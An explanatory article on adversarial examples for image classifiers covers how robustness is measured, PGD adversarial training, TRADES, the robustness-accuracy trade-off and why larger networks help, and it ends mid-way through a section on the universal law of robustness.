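# Adversarial training and larger networks as defences against adversarial inputs, and what they cost to deploy

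## What is an adversarial example, and how is robustness to one measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues described such inputs for deep neural networks in 2014. Researchers have since proposed many defences, many of which later attacks broke. Adversarial training, which teaches a network on altered inputs, has withstood attacks better than most, and it works better in larger networks. Both the training and the larger size require more computation, and a common complaint is that this makes them impractical for everyday products. Judging that complaint requires knowing what a robustness figure measures and what the extra computation achieves.

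Most of the research uses image classifiers. A digital image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns a score for every class it knows ("panda", "gibbon" and so on), and its answer is the class with the highest score. In a neural network, the function contains millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the true class $y$. This loss is close to zero when the network is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. For each parameter, the gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training repeatedly moves every parameter a small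 step against the gradient.

An attacker can hold the parameters fixed and apply the same calculus to the pixels, so that the gradient shows which way to change each pixel to increase the loss. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) did this to GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, using a picture of a panda. They changed each pixel once, by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The picture still looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet classified it as a gibbon, according to the captions in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017).

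Goodfellow and colleagues explain that small changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect. Suppose part of the network computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. Shifting each value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. Each shift is invisible, but $n$ is in the thousands and every shift increases the sum. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, which is why ordinary graininess in a photograph does far less harm.

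### What the attacker may do

An attacker who may change an image without limit can defeat any classifier, since he could replace the image with one of a different object. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which specifies what changes the attacker may make and what he knows about the network. For images, the usual limit is a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the most that any one pixel value may change. The attacker may then add any perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$.

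The most common budget is 8/255. Each colour value in an ordinary image file is a whole number from 0 to 255, so under this budget a value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108. The attacker may change every value in the image at once, each by up to about 3% of the range in either direction. (Some papers write the same budget as 0.031, others as 8.) Researchers keep the budget small so that the image's correct label doesn't change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that with a budget above half the range, an attacker could turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could tell them apart. The budget also excludes some changes that nobody would notice. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel, which changes the pixel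 values along the edges of objects by far more than 8/255.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) distinguishes white-box attackers, who have the network's design and all its weights, from black-box attackers, who have only partial information. White-box attackers can therefore compute the network's gradients. Black-box attackers can exploit the fact that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an input that fools one network often fools another. They can train a substitute network on the target's answers, use the substitute's gradients to make an adversarial example, and send it to the target. They can also estimate the target's gradient from queries alone, but this takes many queries. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calculates that one gradient for a 200×200 colour image requires 120,001 queries.

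### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the test images

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share for which it gives the right answer under every allowed change:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\, f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \,\big],$$

where $f(x)$ is the class the network chooses for image $x$. Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of useful size. What researchers do is run an attack on each test image and count the images on which it fails. The count is an upper bound, since a better attack might have succeeded where this one failed.

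Measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network on small colour pictures and tested it at a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean pictures and 45.8% under a white-box attack of 20 gradient steps. Under 7-step attacks generated on a separately trained copy of the network, its accuracy was 64.2% when the copy was also adversarially trained and 86.0% when the copy had only ordinary training. A seller could truthfully report either of the last two figures as "accuracy under attack", so a robust accuracy means very little unless the attack and budget are given with it.

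Three collections of images supply nearly all the figures.

| Test set | One image | Values per image | Number of images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digit, 28×28, grey | 784 | 60,000 training, 10,000 test | 0.3 (about 76/255) |
| CIFAR-10 | animal or vehicle, 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 50,000 training, 10,000 test | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | photograph in one of 1,000 classes, resized to e.g. 299×299, colour | 268,203 | about 1.28 million training, 50,000 validation | 4/255 |

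MNIST is relatively easy to defend because its pixels are nearly all black or white, so a digit stays readable even after pixel changes of 0.3. An ordinary network that Mądry and colleagues trained on it fell from 99.2% to 6.4% accuracy under a one-step attack, while their adversarially trained one kept 89.3% against the strongest attack they tried. No defence has achieved comparable robustness on pictures of real objects. The standard dataset for robustness research is CIFAR-10, whose ten classes Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. Its images are small, which matters for any argument about cost, because an ImageNet picture holds some 87 times as many values.

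### Defences that only hid the gradient

Suppose a defender rounds every pixel value to one of a few coarse levels before the image enters the network. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient with respect to the pixels is zero and a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. Measured robust accuracy rises sharply, even though all the adversarial examples still exist.

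This mistake was common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to have white-box robustness but had no mathematical proof of it. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

One of the six, thermometer encoding, is a more elaborate version of the staircase. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had scored 80% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when computing the network's output, but replaced the staircase with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. Accuracy dropped to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves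 without the encoding. Another defence resized and padded each image at random, so that the gradient changed from one run to the next. Its designers had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over the random choices, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 32.8% to zero.

The two defences that survived attack both train on adversarial examples. The one from Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A close variant kept about 15% under roughly half the perturbation budget, which is all it had claimed.

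Adaptive attacks, which are designed after a defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works, broke the other defences. Surviving only off-the-shelf attacks is weak evidence of robustness, because no number of failed attacks can rule out one that succeeds. Even without a full adaptive attack, some results are warning signs. The gradient is probably misleading the attack if a one-step attack beats a many-step one, an attacker without the weights beats one who has them, or an attack with an unlimited budget ever fails. Athalye and colleagues also do not count slowness as robustness, so a network that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second.

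### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take skill and time to build, and different people build different ones, so they are poorly suited to comparing many networks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two of them take 100 gradient steps each and adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a new loss introduced in the paper. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, with up to 5,000 queries.

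Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 1,000 leaves its answers unchanged, but brings $p_y$ so close to 1 that the computer rounds the cross-entropy gradient to zero. The gradient can be hidden this way unintentionally. The second loss avoids this by replacing cross-entropy with one difference of scores divided by another, a ratio that stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by the same number.

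Croce and Hein ran the test on 49 published networks with no random component. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the gap was more than 10 percentage points. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 68.7% to 36.45%, and another from 31.4% to zero. The network from Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, using the budgets in the table above for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, admit only networks on which AutoAttack is likely to work: the gradient must not be zero, the output must not depend on chance, and the network must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. They also flag an entry when Square Attack beats the gradient attacks by more than 0.2 points, one of the warning signs already mentioned. They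 added the flag because one network's robust accuracy fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% when they restarted Square Attack 30 times. A leaderboard figure is therefore still an upper bound on robust accuracy, though a much tighter one than the figures most authors report for their own networks.

Critics question whether the score measures anything a user should care about. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most defence papers study abstract games with no link to a specific security concern. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* adds that an intruder who knows the weights and can rewrite pixels inside a company's system might as well change the answer directly, and that a sticker on a stop sign is a likelier threat. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects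 that changes of 8/255 are so strong that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. This last objection is weaker because AutoAttack does not try to evade detectors, whereas a real attacker would. The other two are harder to answer, and Croce and colleagues concede that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment. The score is still the best available measure for working out what a given amount of robustness costs.

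### What there is to pay for

A network's capacity is how complicated a function it can represent. Capacity can't be measured directly, so researchers usually count parameters instead, as *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) does. The parameter count also determines how much storage the network needs. At the usual four bytes each, a million parameters take up four megabytes.

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are additions and multiplications. A GFLOP is a billion of them. A forward pass computes the network's output for one image, and a backward pass then computes the gradients from the loss back through the layers. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) estimate that a backward pass takes as many FLOPs as two forward passes. They tested several sizes of WideResNet, the family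 of image networks most common in this research. The smallest has 36 million parameters, takes up roughly 144 megabytes of storage and needs 10.5 GFLOPs per forward pass. The largest has 266 million parameters, takes up just over a gigabyte and needs 77.6 GFLOPs.

An ordinary training step on one image takes a forward and a backward pass, which together require as much arithmetic as three forward passes. Going through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images 100 times therefore takes as much computation as 15 million forward passes, while answering a query takes one. The developer does the training once, however many people use the network afterwards, but each query needs its own forward pass. Every phone or server that holds a copy of the network also needs space to store it.

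Adversarial training adds attack steps, with their own forward and backward passes, but only during training. It changes the values of the parameters but not their number, so the finished network needs the same storage and the same arithmetic per query as an ordinary network of the same design. A larger network needs more computation both in training and in use. Going from the smallest of those WideResNets to the largest multiplies the storage for each copy and the arithmetic for each query by about 7.4.

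## How does adversarial training make a network robust?

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues kept the average but changed what goes into it. In place of the loss on each image, they put the highest loss that an attacker could cause on that image within the threat model:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

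The inner maximisation holds the parameters fixed and searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the loss on image $x$, as an attacker does. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce the average, $\mathbb{E}$, of these worst-case losses over all images $x$ and their labels $y$. Objectives of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

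A low enough worst-case loss on an image guarantees that the network classifies it correctly under every allowed perturbation, including perturbations from attacks that nobody has invented yet. In practice, training uses the worst perturbation that a particular attack finds in a few steps, so we can expect, but not guarantee, that other attacks won't do much better.

### Finding a bad perturbation

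The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once, then moves every pixel by the whole budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient only describes the loss very close to $x$. In a deep network the slope may be quite different by the time every pixel has moved 8 levels, and FGSM has no way to correct for that. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps, of size $\alpha$, and recomputes the gradient after each one:

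$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any pixel outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, starting from a random point inside the budget. For example, a pixel that may range from 92 to 108 might start at 97. If the gradient points upwards at every step, the pixel moves to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107, and the projection then holds it at 108. If the gradient changes sign because the other pixels have moved too, the pixel moves back down.

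The evidence suggesting that seven such steps get near the worst case is experimental. Theory gives no reason to expect it, since the loss is a bumpy function of 3,072 variables with many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on each of several test images from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at perturbations that were far apart, but the losses there were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much higher peaks than PGD does. That has held up fairly well for their CIFAR-10 network, where AutoAttack later lowered accuracy by only about three more percentage points.

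### One round of training

With an attack in hand, the training loop is short.

1. Take a small batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Add a random perturbation within the budget to each image.
3. Run the PGD steps. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass to get the gradient for the pixels, and the network's parameters stay fixed throughout.
4. Feed the altered images to the network with their original labels, compute the gradient of the loss for the parameters, and move the parameters a small step against it.
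5. Throw the altered images away and take the next batch.

Discarding each adversarial example in step 5 matters because the example exploits the network as it was when the attack ran, and the network changes at every update. The next time the same picture is used, a new attack starts from a new random point.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise protected a network far less than training on attacks of the same size. They tested this on MNIST with a budget of 0.25. Their ordinary network got 89.4% of FGSM examples wrong. Networks trained on two kinds of random noise got 86.2% and 90.4% wrong, while training on FGSM examples cut the error to 17.9%. Random noise mostly cancels out, so training on it rarely exposes the network to harmful changes.

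### Why the gradient at the attacked image is the right one to follow

Step 4 treats the altered image as a fixed training image. But training should lower the worst-case loss, $\phi(\theta) = \max_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$, and the worst perturbation may change when the parameters change. It isn't obvious that we can ignore this.

The usual justification is Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1967. If the loss is smooth in $\theta$ and a single perturbation $\delta^*$ is the worst, then

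$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x+\delta^*,\, y).$$

Intuitively, a tiny change in the parameters moves the worst perturbation only slightly, if at all, and a slight move near a maximum barely changes the loss. Almost all of the change in the loss therefore comes directly from the change in the parameters.

Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. Most contain ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged, so the loss has kinks. Mądry and colleagues reply that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. PGD also finds a local peak in the loss instead of the global one. They answer that the theorem still applies within the smaller region where that peak is the highest, so the update at least makes progress against the adversarial example that PGD found. This seems reasonable as long as the attack is decent.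 *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a substantially suboptimal attack can make the update misleading, and notes that people usually stop the attack early.

A deeper problem arises when several perturbations are tied for worst. Mądry and colleagues had claimed, as a corollary of the theorem, that the gradient at any worst perturbation gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample in which the worst-case loss rises, whatever the learning rate. A made-up case with two parameters shows how this can happen. Suppose two perturbations are equally bad, and the gradient of the loss is $(2, 1)$ at one and $(-2, 1)$ at the other. Stepping against $(2, 1)$ lowers the loss at the first perturbation by 5 units per unit of step size but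 raises it at the second by 3, so the worst-case loss rises. Lowering only the second parameter would reduce the loss at both. In general, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, the best direction depends on all the worst perturbations, and there may be infinitely many.

Latorre and colleagues built a method that approximates the best direction, and on CIFAR-10 it made networks robust faster than PGD training did early on. But they also report that PGD training still does better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation (a standard way of rescaling the values between layers), and that current theory can't explain why. So the case for step 4 is mostly empirical. In the runs of Mądry and colleagues, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily, as one would hope.

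### A linear classifier, worked through

These complications don't arise for a linear classifier, and we can write down exactly what adversarial training does. Suppose there are two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The classifier computes a score $w^\top x + b$ and outputs $+1$ if the score is positive. The margin, $y(w^\top x + b)$, is positive when the output is correct and grows with confidence.

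As with any weighted sum of pixels, the attacker does best by shifting each one by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight. This lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has a weight of size 0.01, the absolute weights add up to 30.72, and with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ the attacker moves the score by

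$$\frac{8}{255} \times 30.72 \approx 0.96.$$

Shifting every pixel by the same amount in a random direction would typically move the score by only about 0.017.

The logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy, is $\log(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$. It only ever falls as the margin grows, so the attack that minimises the margin also maximises the loss, and the inner maximisation has an exact solution:

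$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L = \log\Big(1 + e^{-\left(y(w^\top x+b)\; -\; \varepsilon\|w\|_1\right)}\Big)$$

Adversarial training is therefore ordinary training with 0.96 subtracted from every margin. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this in 2014, though their printed formula has a sign error for the class $-1$. In ordinary training, an image with a margin of 0.5 has a loss of 0.47. Subtracting 0.96 lowers the margin to $-0.46$ and raises the loss to 0.95, so training keeps increasing the margin of an image that the classifier already gets right.

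Training can lower this loss by raising the clean margins or by shrinking the weights. Each unit of weight on a pixel lowers the margin under attack by $\varepsilon$ and raises it by the pixel's average evidence for the correct class, where the average counts images with small margins more heavily. If that evidence is less than $\varepsilon$, the pixel lowers the margin overall, so training shrinks its weight towards zero. Adversarial training thus removes weak evidence from the classifier's decision, because the attacker can reverse weak evidence within the budget.

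This resembles $L^1$ weight decay, an older technique that adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the loss. However, the weight decay penalty does not shrink as the margin grows, whereas a deduction from the margin has little effect on the loss once the margin is large. At a margin of 5, subtracting 0.96 raises the loss by only about 0.01. For one type of MNIST network, Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, while weight decay with a coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer kept its training error above 5%.

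The linear case also shows one way training can go wrong. Suppose a pixel leans towards the right class by 0.01 and the attacker's budget is 0.031. If the pixel's weight is positive, the attacker pushes it to lean the wrong way by 0.021. A classifier refitted from scratch on the altered images would give the pixel a negative weight. The attacker would then push the other way, and the next refit would make the weight positive again. This cycle would repeat forever. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved that this kind of alternation may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique, provably robust equilibrium. Small updates limit the swings in this example because the weight only just crosses zero before the attack reverses.

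### What it achieved in deep networks

A deep network has no such formula, but Mądry and colleagues found something similar inside their MNIST network. Its first layer had 32 filters, small patterns of weights that the network slides across the image. Adversarial training had switched off all but three, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. Each of these filters acts as a brightness cut-off, outputting zero for any pixel below a certain value. If a pixel stays below the cut-off even after the attacker has added the full 0.3, the change has no effect on the output. The filters came from training and were not designed by hand. When the researchers built the same features into a network by hand and skipped the adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

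Their main CIFAR-10 result, from 2017, compares two copies of one network at a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 7-step PGD | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial (7-step PGD) | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Later networks have exceeded these figures, but the pattern is typical. Adversarial training raised accuracy under the strongest of these attacks by 42 points, but the network still misclassified more than half the images. Training on FGSM examples instead gave 0% accuracy under either PGD attack. Clean accuracy fell by 8 points, so the error rate on unattacked images more than doubled, from 4.8% to 12.7%.

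### TRADES, and choosing how much clean accuracy to give up

The objective of Mądry and colleagues has no setting for how much clean accuracy to sacrifice, apart from the budget itself. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) supplied one in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They start by splitting the robust error, which is 100% minus the robust accuracy, into two parts:

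$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The natural error is the share of images that the network gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary (the border between inputs it assigns to different classes) for the attacker to push them across. Under 20-step PGD, the adversarially trained network in the table has a robust error of 54.2%, made up of 12.7 points of natural error and 41.5 points of boundary error. The ordinary network has 4.8 points of natural error and 91.7 points of boundary error.

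Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss. In the form that most people use, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,L(\theta, x, y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

where $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for $x$, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how far an attacker can move the network's output away from what it was on that image. It makes no use of the correct label, so it rewards consistency, even on images where the network is consistently wrong. PGD still finds the perturbation, except that it now climbs the divergence instead of the cross-entropy.

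In TRADES, the weight $\beta$ adjusts the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy but doesn't remove it. At $\beta = 0$, this is ordinary training. As $\beta$ grows, training pushes the decision boundary further from the images, and clean accuracy usually falls. TRADES won the final round of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge and remains a standard baseline.

### Is the loss of clean accuracy unavoidable?

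Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification problem where robustness conflicts with accuracy. According to the summary in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a classifier can reach high accuracy by combining many weakly informative features, but a robust classifier has to ignore them all.

Suppose an input has 3,072 features, each random noise with a standard deviation of 1 around a mean of +0.04 for one class and −0.04 for the other. A single feature is nearly useless, but averaging all of them shrinks the noise to about 0.018, and the sign of the average gives the right class 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.08 can turn the mean of +0.04 into −0.04, which reduces accuracy to 1.3%. A better classifier doesn't help, because the altered inputs of one class now have exactly the same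 statistics as the unaltered inputs of the other. If the input also has one strong feature that is right 90% of the time and that the attacker can't flip, a robust classifier should use that feature alone, even though this limits its accuracy to 90%.

So the loss is unavoidable in some problems. It may be avoidable for photographs, because the example depends on a budget large enough to turn one class into the other. Researchers choose 8/255 so that this doesn't happen to pictures. People can still recognise the altered images, so at least one classifier, human vision, does well on both the original and altered versions. A more likely explanation for photographs seems to be that networks rely on cues that people don't need. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes this explanation to Ilyas and colleagues, who blamed features that predict the class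 well but change under small perturbations.

Other theorists have blamed the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy on the simplicity of the classifier. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes a result by Nakkiran for linear classifiers on one particular problem, where the robust error plus some power of the ordinary error is always at least 1. Driving the ordinary error to zero therefore forces the robust error towards 100%. Nakkiran interpreted this to mean that robustness conflicts with simplicity, and that a more complex classifier could be both robust and accurate.

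Morris and colleagues prove a similar result for two-class problems. They allow classifiers of any shape and compare the decision region of the best robust classifier with that of the most accurate one possible. Within any bounded part of the input space, the gap between the two regions is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ if the ideal boundary is smooth, and a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if it has corners. They contrast this with earlier impossibility results, including that of Tsipras and colleagues, which they describe as applying to linear classifiers. But in the example above, the impossibility result holds for every classifier, linear or not. The two results are compatible because the new bound is informative when the budget is small compared with the distance between the classes, which isn't the case in the example.

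The theorem is also hard to apply in practice. It concerns the position of the boundary, not the share of correct answers. In its version for finite data, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as $(1/\varepsilon)^{1.5d}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. With $d = 3{,}072$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, that number has nearly 7,000 digits, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Fewer samples might be enough, since the requirement is sufficient but perhaps not necessary, and real pictures occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that the loss will disappear in networks that people can train.

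Adversarial training clearly still lowers image classifiers' accuracy on clean images. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, call this loss an obstacle to using adversarial training in real applications, but they also present evidence that some of it is unnecessary. They adversarially trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and identified the images it classified correctly but misclassified under an attack with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Weakening or dropping the training attack on just those images left robustness almost unchanged, and a suitably weak attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images badly damaged robustness. They argue that the network learns nothing general from full-strength perturbations of borderline images, which only make its decision boundary more convoluted.

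Wang and colleagues report that the training method they built on this finding improves the trade-off over four standard methods and 14 more specialised ones. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, say that their method breaks the trade-off by raising both clean and robust accuracy. Both methods were compared with other adversarially trained networks. Improving on those is progress, but it doesn't show that a robust network can match the clean accuracy of an ordinary one. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* reports that extra unlabelled training images also improve both kinds of accuracy. With small training sets, however, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) found in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* that adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy for some perturbations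 that a person would notice.

Adversarial training sometimes doesn't reduce accuracy on clean inputs when the task involves something other than photographs. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the clean error from 0.94% to 0.84% by adding adversarial examples to training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), which studies models that rank or grade text, reports that adversarial training frequently improved both robustness and ordinary performance. The 8-point loss from 2017 is therefore a poor predictor of the loss on other tasks.

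### Attacks unlike the ones in training

The min-max objective covers only the perturbations in its allowed set. Mądry and colleagues tested their networks at budgets other than the one used in training. Accuracy was equal or better at smaller budgets, as expected. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after the budget passed 0.3, as would happen if the network relied on fixed brightness cut-offs.

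They also measured perturbations with the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. It allows a large change to a few pixels if the rest stay nearly the same. The MNIST network kept fairly good accuracy, even against changes big enough to confuse a person. Its robustness seems to carry over to this new threat, although PGD can fail simply because a cut-off has zero gradient for every pixel below it, even if the network isn't robust.

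To make a network robust to more kinds of attack, the inner maximisation can run several kinds on each image, and the network then trains on whichever result raises the loss most. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) is an early example of training against several perturbation types at once. This goal is harder to reach than robustness to a single type, because an image now counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every kind of attack. The combined robust accuracy therefore can't exceed the lowest of the separate figures. Each additional attack also adds computation to training, and the network still trains only against attacks its designers thought of.

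*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* shows that training against one kind of attack sometimes protects against another, but not reliably enough to assume without testing. Its experiments include attacks that swap or perturb words and characters, in some cases using gradients to choose the swap, and attacks that inject extra content, such as a whole sentence. Stronger training on swaps consistently improved robustness to swaps, but its effect against injected content was often weak or mixed, and sometimes it made the model more vulnerable. Training on injected content was the clearest way to resist injection, but it usually gave less protection against swaps. The exception was reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. For these models, training on injected content also protected well against swaps, even better than PGD training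 did.

Researchers are still developing methods to defend against several kinds of attack, including those proposed in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) and *TaFD* (2026). *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) judges that redesigned losses such as TRADES improve only marginally on plain adversarial training across different threat levels. It reports that larger networks are more robust across attack budgets, but considers both larger networks and combinations of several networks too computationally demanding for real-world deployment. That judgement appears in a survey of related work and doesn't distinguish the computation needed to train a larger network from the computation needed to run it.

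## Why does a robust network need to be larger?

The usual explanation for why adversarial training works better in larger networks is geometric. Suppose class A has two points in a plane, at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and class B has one, at (2, 1). The horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the classes, so a linear classifier can get all three points right. If an attacker can shift each coordinate by up to ε, each point becomes a square of half-width ε, and a robust classifier has to give the same answer everywhere in a square. At ε = 0.4 the same line still works, because the A squares reach up to height 0.4 and the B square reaches down only to 0.6.

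At ε = 0.8, no straight line separates the two A squares from the B square. The tops of the A squares are at height 0.8, so any line that keeps both squares on one side also keeps the point halfway between their tops, (2, 0.8), on that side. The B square contains that point, since it covers heights from 0.2 to 1.8. The A and B squares don't overlap, so a robust classifier exists, but its boundary has to bend. A V with its tip at (2, −1.5) that rises two units for every unit sideways passes above both A squares and below the B square. As ε grows, the V has to get steeper, and at ε = 1 the squares touch and no classifier can be robust on all three points.

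In a ReLU network, the bends in the boundary come from hidden units, so a boundary with more bends generally takes more parameters. We can't tell from the example how many bends the boundary needs for real photographs, or whether it needs any.

### The capacity experiments

Mądry and colleagues drew a similar picture and then tested the idea on networks of different sizes. Their smallest MNIST network, with roughly 13,000 parameters, had a layer of 2 filters, a layer of 4 filters, and a layer of 64 units that each took input from everything in the layer before. They repeatedly doubled all three numbers. Each doubling roughly quadruples the parameter count, because most parameters are connections between two layers that both double. For CIFAR-10 they compared a standard ResNet, the design from which WideResNets derive, with a copy that had ten times as many filters in most layers. They trained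 the networks on clean images, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples.

After ordinary training, larger networks resisted one-step attacks somewhat better than smaller ones, especially when the perturbation budget was small, but they were little better against PGD, a multi-step attack. Training on FGSM examples at the full budget didn't help against PGD either, because FGSM produces such a narrow range of perturbations that a network can learn to resist only those.

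With PGD training, larger networks were much more robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, read the MNIST plot as showing a jump in robust accuracy from roughly 10% to roughly 90% at around 200,000 parameters, two doublings above the starting size. Robust accuracy then rose slowly to about 95% at 3 million parameters.

With adversarial training, the smallest networks learned to assign every image to the same class, which gives an accuracy of about 10% when there are ten classes. Ordinary training would have made the same networks accurate. The training objective probably explains this. A network that gives each class a probability of 10% has a loss of $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ on every image, and no attack can raise it. If a small network's worst-case loss is higher than 2.30 whenever it distinguishes between digits, then ignoring the image gives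 a lower loss.

Above that size, the loss on adversarial examples kept falling as the networks grew. Adversarial examples transferred less well between larger networks, so size also helped against black-box attackers.

### The universal law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke offer a more general argument, based on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between the change in its output and the distance its input moved. Suppose a classifier outputs +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and has Lipschitz constant $L$. An attacker must move an image by at least $1/L$ to change the answer, so a small constant guarantees robustness.

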